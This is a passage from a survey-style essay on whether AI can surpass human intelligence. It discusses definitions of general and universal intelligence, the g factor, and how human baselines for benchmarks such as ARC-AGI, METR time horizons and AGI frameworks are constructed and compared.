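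Anthropic's other statements are more cautious. In July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and fell short of Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities.

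Outsiders have little evidence for checking these claims. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence is too limited to forecast the automation of AI research and comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. So there is good evidence that AI now does a substantial share of the work of AI research, but not yet that this has produced a self-sustaining acceleration.

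Whether machines ever surpass people will also depend on what people decide. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were a lack of motivation and active efforts to prevent it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged slower development, while President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

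## Whether human intelligence is general, and whether one scale can rank minds

Chalmers ranks minds from a mouse to the most intelligent person and beyond, and most definitions of AGI treat people as the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, reject that model in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human abilities are highly specialised, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

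If they are right, this is another failure of self-knowledge, and an understandable one. People know they are bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads because they have tried it, but they have no reason to notice a weakness at tasks nobody attempts.

### Human blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, and the second is that people as a species can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They answer the first by pointing out that an ordinary adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They answer the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen has adapted to chess about as well as a person can, yet writing a program that plays far better is not particularly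 hard. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

The example shows that human standards are a poor guide to how well something can be done. It is weaker evidence against generality, which concerns how many kinds of things a mind can do rather than how well it does each one. People can learn chess, for example, even though they did not evolve to play it.

Better evidence comes from tasks that people can barely do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites studies of people attempting the travelling salesman problem. Given a few points on a flat map, people find nearly the shortest route by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a trivial program that always moves to the farthest point. The two tasks look almost alike, but only the first resembles finding one's way home. People are also good at fitting flat shapes together, but they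 are much worse with solid ones and cannot do it in four dimensions.

Pen, paper and computers help with some of these tasks. Chollet accepts that tools and collaboration make people more general, but he considers the gain incremental.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two begin with each pair of digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Any rule for guessing is therefore right about exactly four of the eight, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or break. A learner can beat chance only if some sequences are more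 common than others and its rule suits the common ones.

The theorem rules out any mind, human or artificial, that is better than all others at every possible problem. It does not limit how broad a mind can be in the actual world, because actual problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities. Chollet notes that the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. For example, a learner that assumes objects persist when nobody is looking will be right about a vast number of real situations.

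Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system dividing finite energy among endlessly many tasks has almost none for each, so they would not use the same AI to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry. This makes sense when tasks have nothing in common. They acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, and that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. They count this routing as specialisation, but a comparison with people should consider what the whole system can do. A machine that chose reliably among a thousand specialists would still be broad.

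### General or universal

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already rejected LeCun's view in December 2025. He wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute.

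Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people lack the time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if brains resemble Turing machines. They also think this resemblance is far from obvious.

Both sides use a standard that almost guarantees their answer. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could also run any program, so generality in Hassabis's sense would not distinguish people from laptops. But if the standard is all possible problems, every mind and machine fails. For example, nearly all the rules that answer yes or no to every string of 100 binary digits follow no pattern, so the only way to store one is a table of about 10³⁰ answers, which no brain or data centre could hold. Nobody has any use for such a rule. A more informative standard would be how many of the tasks that matter to somebody a person could learn in a lifetime.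 By that standard, people are very broad but not unlimited.

The two men also disagree about current AI. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. LeCun argues that today's language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not accumulated knowledge and skill.

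Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a research goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". An AI would have it if it could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They would measure how fast a system learns new skills rather than test it on an endless list of skills it already has. Researchers would still have to choose which new skills to test, since a system might learn languages quickly and carpentry slowly. The proposal also leaves open what makes a task useful. The goal is at least as ambitious as many definitions they reject, because "any task humans can do" covers more than most definitions of AGI, although the system would not have to master every task at once.

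### Universal intelligence

The universal intelligence that Hassabis had in mind has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They express it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far;
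- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward;
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can never exceed 1;
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- Σ adds up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate.

In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess.

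There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Under this formula, each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses using a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

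Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in one complicated environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that only records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the brain is built to process information from human senses, and they suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

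Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. *K* also depends on the programming language, which is a more serious problem. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe in one language might take five in another that has a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple.

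Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be:

1. Pick any behaviour that a computer can follow, however foolish.
2. Imagine an environment that gives no further reward to an agent once it departs from that behaviour.
3. Choose a language in which this environment has a very short description, so that it dominates the total.

The foolish agent now scores close to the maximum. A similar change of language can move the theoretical agent with the highest possible score in the original language close to the minimum. Hutter, who helped devise the measure, and Leike therefore call it "entirely subjective". These languages are contrived. A natural one might give sensible rankings, but researchers have not agreed on which language is natural.

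The weights cause trouble even if the language is fixed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way to compare agents, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter's formula can therefore put every mind on one scale only after someone chooses a language, which amounts to deciding which environments matter.

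### Efficiency in learning

Chollet makes that decision openly. He thinks that a measure of intelligence has to refer to a particular range of tasks, and he recommends the range that matters to people. Within it, he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. "Priors" are the relevant information that the system has before training, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the simplest behaviour that works in training needs a lot of changes to work in the final test. The value is how much somebody cares about the task.

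Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and a value of 1. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7. The first scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 2, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5. They play equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's example of skill without much intelligence is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on 45,000 years of play and could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

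A machine could therefore surpass everyone in skill and still trail people in intelligence as Chollet defines it. He sees no reason in principle why machines should trail people, since people need not be the most efficient learners possible. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. For example, a patient who needs a diagnosis will care whether the machine is right rather than how many cases it studied. Efficiency matters more when the disease is new and there are few cases to study.

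### The g factor

Psychologists speak of general intelligence for a different reason. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do better than average on others, such as spatial puzzles. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. To summarise it, psychologists give many tests to many people, calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, and find the single factor that best accounts for the correlations. They call this factor *g*.

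The *g* factor describes differences between people, so it does not prove that any individual has a single general ability. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson showed that many separate abilities could produce the same correlations between tests. Suppose ten abilities vary independently and equally from person to person, and each test score is the sum of six of them. Two tests that share four abilities will correlate at 4/6, or about .67, although none of the ten is general intelligence.

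The pattern also need not hold for machines. Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. If researchers tested people at running, swimming and basketball, the results would all correlate, and a "physical *g* factor" would emerge. But researchers couldn't use that factor to infer from a motorcycle's speed that it can swim. Similarly, a woman who can multiply large numbers in her head is probably good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator is not.

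Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, apply this point to IQ tests. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but performance on such puzzles is at best correlated with a wider ability in humans, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has that ability.

Language models might have a *g* factor of their own, since developers build them in similar ways and larger ones tend to do better on many tests. However, *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) finds that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a website where users compare models' answers. Even a strong factor among language models would not show how to compare a model with a person.

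### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model, in which AI moves up a single scale from narrow ability through the human level to superintelligence. They regard intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because the number of possible goals and environments is enormous, producing one score requires someone to sort them into types, decide how much each type counts, and choose a way to combine the results. One method might score a system at 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

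They do not think that comparing everything with people solves the problem. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they can function in very few places in the universe. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. In image recognition, for example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in 2014 how to alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but a neural network misidentifies it. Critics took such errors as proof that networks do not really learn what objects are. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that networks were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to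 optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a system because of one absurd mistake, but the mistake may still matter a great deal in practice. If a small sticker can make a car misread a stop sign, its passengers are at risk, even though people have blind spots too.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defends the opposite view, that one definition should cover both people and AI. Otherwise "more intelligent" would mean something different when comparing two machines than when comparing two people. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This definition could give the word the same meaning for people and AI, but it does not provide a single scale for ranking them. If one mind is better at predicting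 the weather and another at predicting how a friend will take bad news, someone still has to decide which kind of prediction counts for more.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of looking for a hidden quality called intelligence, starting with a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They warn that an average can hide important differences, such as whether a model fails at trivial tasks or only at the hardest, so they also want to measure how performance declines as tasks become more difficult. The average also depends on how often each kind of task appears in the range.

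### When "surpass" has a clear meaning

Suppose a person and an AI system take three tests, each marked out of 10.

| | First test | Second test | Third test | Total with equal weights | Total with the third test doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| System | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

The way the scores are combined can change who ranks higher, even though the abilities of the person and the system stay the same. The system leads by 21 to 18 if the tests count equally, but the person leads by 24 to 23 if the third test counts double. They tie when the third test counts 1.75 times as much as each of the others. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also puts the person ahead, by 216 to 180.

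Some comparisons do not depend on such choices. If the system raised its third score from 2 to 6, it would equal the person on that test and beat the person on the other two. It would then have the higher total whatever positive weight each test had. Superintelligence comes close to this standard because it has to exceed people in virtually all domains. Defining it therefore requires a list of domains, but hardly requires a way to weigh them.

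The purpose of a comparison can also determine how much weight each test gets. Suppose the tests cover legal research, drafting contracts and comforting distressed clients. A law firm that needs only research and drafting can ignore the third test, and the system leads by 19 to 12. A firm that wants someone to meet bereaved families may require a score of at least 5 for comforting clients, which rules the system out whatever its other scores. The two firms can agree on every score and still choose differently without either being mistaken. But if nobody specifies a purpose, the original scores do not justify saying that the system surpasses or trails the person.

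## How human performance is turned into a measuring standard

A law firm that wants to know whether a system drafts contracts better than people has to find out how well people draft them. To produce a human baseline, researchers choose which abilities to measure, write tasks, recruit people, set the conditions and compare the results. A choice at any of these steps can change how the same system compares with people. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the baselines used in AI research. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the faults that the review documented: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and results without estimates of uncertainty.

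### Choosing the tasks

François Chollet's ARC puzzles are a useful example because several groups have tested people on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, with as little help as possible from knowledge or language.

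To choose tasks for the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidates on 407 people, who received $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. The final set contains only tasks that at least two people solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. In that sense people can solve 100% of the benchmark, but individual attempts succeeded about 75% of the time when averaged by task and 66% over all attempted test grids.

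This rule allows some tasks that most people fail. If only 30% of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is 9% when two people try it and about 85% when ten do. A model that solved 80% of the tasks would score below the 100% standard but still beat a typical human attempt.

Some benchmark makers also select tasks by testing machines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best language models of the time. This makes people look better by comparison, at least until new models appear. Designers' preference for tasks that a program can mark automatically favours machines instead. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the surroundings keep changing. *Pathways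 to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) likewise argues that benchmarks reward success on well-specified problems, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing.

### Recruiting people

For years the human score on the private tasks of the first ARC benchmark came from two people. They scored 97% and 98%, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that between them they solved every task. In *H-ARC* (2024), people recruited online averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks, with three attempts per task. Chollet and colleagues say that the public tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so the two testers' higher scores cannot be due to easier tasks. The two must have been unusually good at the puzzles or tried unusually hard.

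The difference mattered in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another hidden set, at an estimated $20,000 per task. That beat the average online participant but not the two testers.

"Expert" baselines need the same care. According to Romero and colleagues, experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when they answer questions in their own field. A chemist would probably do worse if the physics and biology questions were included. A model that scores 70% on the whole set therefore matches a team of specialists and has a breadth few of them share.

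Researchers also decide whose results to count. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which tested people on another set of grid puzzles, used some extremely simple tasks to identify and exclude participants who were not trying or had ignored the instructions. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do, but it raises the human average. Dropouts also affect the average. Depending on how well H-ARC's dropouts would have done, its average of 64.2% could have been as low as 55.9% or as high as 68.9%.

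### Setting the conditions

H-ARC's participants averaged 47.8% on their first attempt, and two more attempts raised the baseline by over 16 points. A comparison with a model that gets one attempt should use the lower figure. Burnell and colleagues want people to receive the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the machine. This is difficult because, for example, people see an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, while a language model usually receives it as rows of numbers.

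If conditions cannot be identical, researchers can at least report the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications and resources they had, and how they were recruited. Developers without a baseline should explain why. These details would not correct a poor baseline, but they would show readers whom the model was compared with.

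Even a simple average can be unclear. Chollet and colleagues say that people took 2.7 minutes on average to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next version of the benchmark, puts the average at about five minutes.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Instead of comparing scores, METR uses people to measure how long tasks are. Kwa and colleagues define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They calculate it in three steps:

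1. Skilled professionals who do not already know the particular project attempt a task. Its length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, *t* is two hours.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. A statistical program finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's results to *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))), where *p* is the model's chance of success.

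When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The other value, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For o3, *h* was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks roughly one-fifth as long as their time horizon, which for o3 would be about 22 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also predicts that o3 would complete about 20% of tasks that take around nine hours, five times its horizon. A time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in that time.

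Human time is a meaningful unit, and it lets researchers compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any single benchmark. But the horizon is only as reliable as the human times. On the two sets that contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and *t* excludes the failures. If slow workers tend to fail or give up, the recorded time will be shorter than most people would need. It is also unclear whether a model with a 50% success rate trails people who themselves succeeded about half the time.

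*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its new human times come from 495 correct answers in 733 attempts. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. They do not report how many people took part because their two sets of records do not share an identifier.

Timing people is also expensive, especially on long tasks, because a single attempt at a 30-hour task takes a professional most of a working week. Kwa and colleagues had human attempts for 148 of 169 tasks and estimated the length of the other 21. In METR's enlarged set of January 2026, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. The measurements are therefore weakest for the tasks that matter most when testing the strongest models.

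The choice of people can change the result even more. When METR tested people on problems in its own software, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore count as a task of between 100 minutes and six hours. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's horizons therefore measure models against capable newcomers rather than people who already know the job.

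### A score for the whole mind

METR's tasks mostly involve software, but to compare a machine with a whole human mind, researchers need a list of what minds can do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, derives one from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory by analysing more than a century of mental tests to find which scores rise and fall together. The resulting list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

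| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

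The separate scores are more informative than the totals. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which the framework tests with requests such as summarising the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model may seem to remember last week's work because its software gives it the entire record to read again. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated material. If rereading worked as well as memory, it would be odd to count it as a shortfall in ability.

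The framework's main weakness as a comparison with people is that 100% is a specification rather than a measured human score. It describes someone who has mastered every tested area, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. Many educated adults would lose points on calculus or on recognising musical rhythms. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean that it had 57% of an educated adult's ability. People also score the models by hand and may disagree. Burnell and colleagues mention this framework among existing measures of progress towards AGI, which they say lack robust comparisons with human performance.

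### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues is meant to supply that comparison. It lists eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

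Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Researchers would test a system on a range of tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. So far, Burnell and colleagues have illustrated this method only with invented systems.

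They suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be. Abilities tend to correlate, but even if every pair correlated at .5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would pass. A system could therefore fail this test and still have more even abilities than most people.

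A stricter standard is to reach the 99th percentile on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues prefer this to beating the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate and one exceptional participant can raise it. The 99th percentile is less affected, but in a sample of 1,000 it still depends on about ten people. The system's scores are also uncertain, because the same model can score very differently when it repeats a task, and a test of attention may partly measure another ability, such as reading.

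### Norming difficulty to everyone alive

Romero and colleagues use a much broader reference group, the population of the world. They define the difficulty of a question as

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the proportion of all people who would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. (They also use a variant that adds half a level, which would put the 1% question at 2.5.) Each step up the scale is meant to have the same meaning for every ability, so researchers could compare a model's mathematics with its knowledge of history.

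Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start with results from existing tests and use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. One question comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Students are given a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and must work out how fast he walks if each pace is 0.8 metres. 19% of students answered correctly, which would be level 0.72. The language model receives the question, the 19% and a description of the students. It then estimates the success rate for the whole world, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. If its estimate were 10%, the question would move up to level 1.

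To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' predictions were hardly better than the raw results of individual countries. Their average errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the raw results, and they correlated less well with the true rates, at .53 to .71 instead of .83. The correlation was about .59 in a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States and England, but .02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt.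 Romero and colleagues regard this gap as a measure of cultural distance that better models may overcome. For now, it is a serious fault in a method for estimating what the whole world can do, because the estimates are worst for people unlike those best represented in the models' training data.

The real task is harder than the check, where the subgroup was part of the group whose result the model had to predict, and everyone in both had taken the test. No comparable result exists for the world's population. An average error in percentage points can also hide large errors on difficult questions. An error of 3 points hardly matters if half of all people can answer, but if the true rate is 1%, an estimate of 4% moves the question from level 2 to 1.4.

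Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a standard based on the whole world's population may be easier for a machine to reach than one based on healthy, educated adults, because the population includes babies and people with dementia.

### What the lists may leave out

None of these frameworks relies on people's introspection about how their minds work, so the mistakes Nisbett and Wilson documented do not affect them directly. But gaps in people's understanding of their own minds can still affect what they choose to test.

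The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on differences between people. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't show how they differ, and its results cannot correlate with anything else, so psychologists who want to tell people apart have little use for it. For instance, a test for adults will not ask whether a cup is still there after someone puts a hat over it, because nearly every adult knows that it is. Chollet and colleagues did something similar with ARC-AGI-2, putting tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set instead of the test. Yet Moravec's paradox suggests that machines may fail at the things that people find too easy to notice.

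The newer frameworks partly correct for this. *A Definition of AGI* includes questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they draw on brain imaging and patient studies as well as mental tests. Patients can reveal abilities that others take for granted. A patient who can no longer form new memories, for example, shows how much ordinary conversation depends on forming them.

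Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These abilities are hard to test with short questions that have one right answer. A test of learning, for instance, may have to follow someone for weeks.

The results of Romero and colleagues suggest the same problem. They used a language model to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, following written descriptions of each level. Questions at higher levels should be harder for people. For the amount of work required, the estimated success rate fell by a factor of about 32 with each extra level. For spatial reasoning, it fell by a factor of only about 1.3, and for social cognition, higher levels appeared to be easier. Romero and colleagues attribute the last result to a shortage of examples. But the written descriptions may also be wrong about what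 makes a social problem hard, or the language model's estimates of how people would do may be inaccurate.

Researchers can write new tests to fill a gap they know about. An ability that nobody has recognised is a bigger problem, because people may notice it only when a machine passes every test and then fails at work that people manage easily. This is a good reason to also test systems on the actual work they will do, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

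### Individuals and groups

Almost all these standards describe individuals. Fletcher and Khan observe that definitions of AGI often leave open whether AI has to match one person, several people or all of humanity. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), first published by The Conversation, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger argue that comparing AI with individuals is a mistake. Nobody invents a language or builds a science alone, and groups can outperform their ablest members if they are diverse and communicate well. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that AI learns from a narrow part of humanity, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In their view, a machine that beats individuals in exams has not surpassed human intelligence.

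H-ARC shows how much the choice of human standard can matter. The average participant solved 64.2% of the evaluation tasks, but 98.8% were solved by at least one participant. The second figure exaggerates what a group would achieve, because the researchers knew the right answers, whereas a group submitting a single answer per task would have to recognise which member was right.

One reply is that the standard should fit the claim. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out the combined knowledge of all educated people because it defines human-level AI by what one well-educated person can do. An employer deciding whether software could do a clerk's job needs to compare it with a clerk, not with all of humanity. The objection is stronger against someone who concludes from a comparison with individuals that AI has surpassed humanity.

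Another reply is that AI systems can also work in groups. The copies of OpenAI's model that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem reportedly exchanged messages, although Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. If people may work together, AI systems should be allowed to as well, with a similar limit on time and money. Even a person who sits an examination alone relies on a language and an education that other people created. If these count towards the person's ability, it is hard to see why a model's training data should not count towards the model's.

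These replies do not provide a baseline for large groups. Researchers can compare a group of ten people with ten copies of a model, but they cannot hire an entire scientific field for a decade as a control group. At that scale, the best available evidence is whether AI solves problems that a field has already worked on for decades.

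## Whether people and machines are judged by the same standard

Test scores measure how well a system solves problems, but people usually decide that someone is intelligent by talking to them and watching what they do. In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that anyone who judges language models the same way should conclude that the models have human-level intelligence.

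### The exchange in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
2. People judge whether others have it from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of machines.
4. Current language models behave as generally intelligent people do.
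5. Therefore they have general intelligence.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that people infer intelligence "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", with no single decisive test. In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson explains that the argument uses a scale of evidence running from ordinary conversation, through expert work such as olympiad medals, to revolutionary discoveries. On this view, the leading models have reached the expert level, and hardly any person reaches the highest.

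Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence replied in April. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that only one of the two is a black box:

1. Behaviour justifies attributing intelligence only if no other explanation of the behaviour is good enough.
2. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so in the case of people there is no rival explanation.
3. People built language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation.
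4. That principle is enough to explain what the models do.
5. Therefore their behaviour does not justify attributing intelligence to them.

Vannacci writes that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. He doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the known principle explains what models do. "It predicts the next piece of text" also describes language models from 2019 that could barely add, so it cannot explain why later ones solve olympiad problems. The principle describes what training rewards, not the method a network acquires as a result. Similarly, natural selection rewards reproduction, but that does not explain how a mathematician found a proof. Vannacci's *Intelligenza umana e LLM* anticipates part of this objection. It accepts that it is often hard to retrace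 how a model produced a particular answer, but calls such a system complex rather than mysterious. That may be true, but it does not supply the missing explanation.

Even if researchers could explain a model completely, down to the last parameter, it would not follow that the model lacked intelligence. A complete list of the instructions that Stockfish executes would explain every move, but Stockfish would still have given up a bishop to force checkmate. The same applies to people. If neuroscientists could derive every sentence a woman speaks from the activity of her neurons, then by Vannacci's reasoning her behaviour would no longer justify calling her intelligent, even though the neuroscientists would have explained how she thinks.

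Vannacci could answer that people based the concept of intelligence on themselves, so they count as intelligent however their brains turn out to work. But then people would still count as intelligent if their brains were fully understood, so understanding how a machine works cannot by itself disqualify it. His demand for behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain is also impossible to meet, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, however able it is. If the brain is a physical system, the same is true of people.

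### What else counts as evidence

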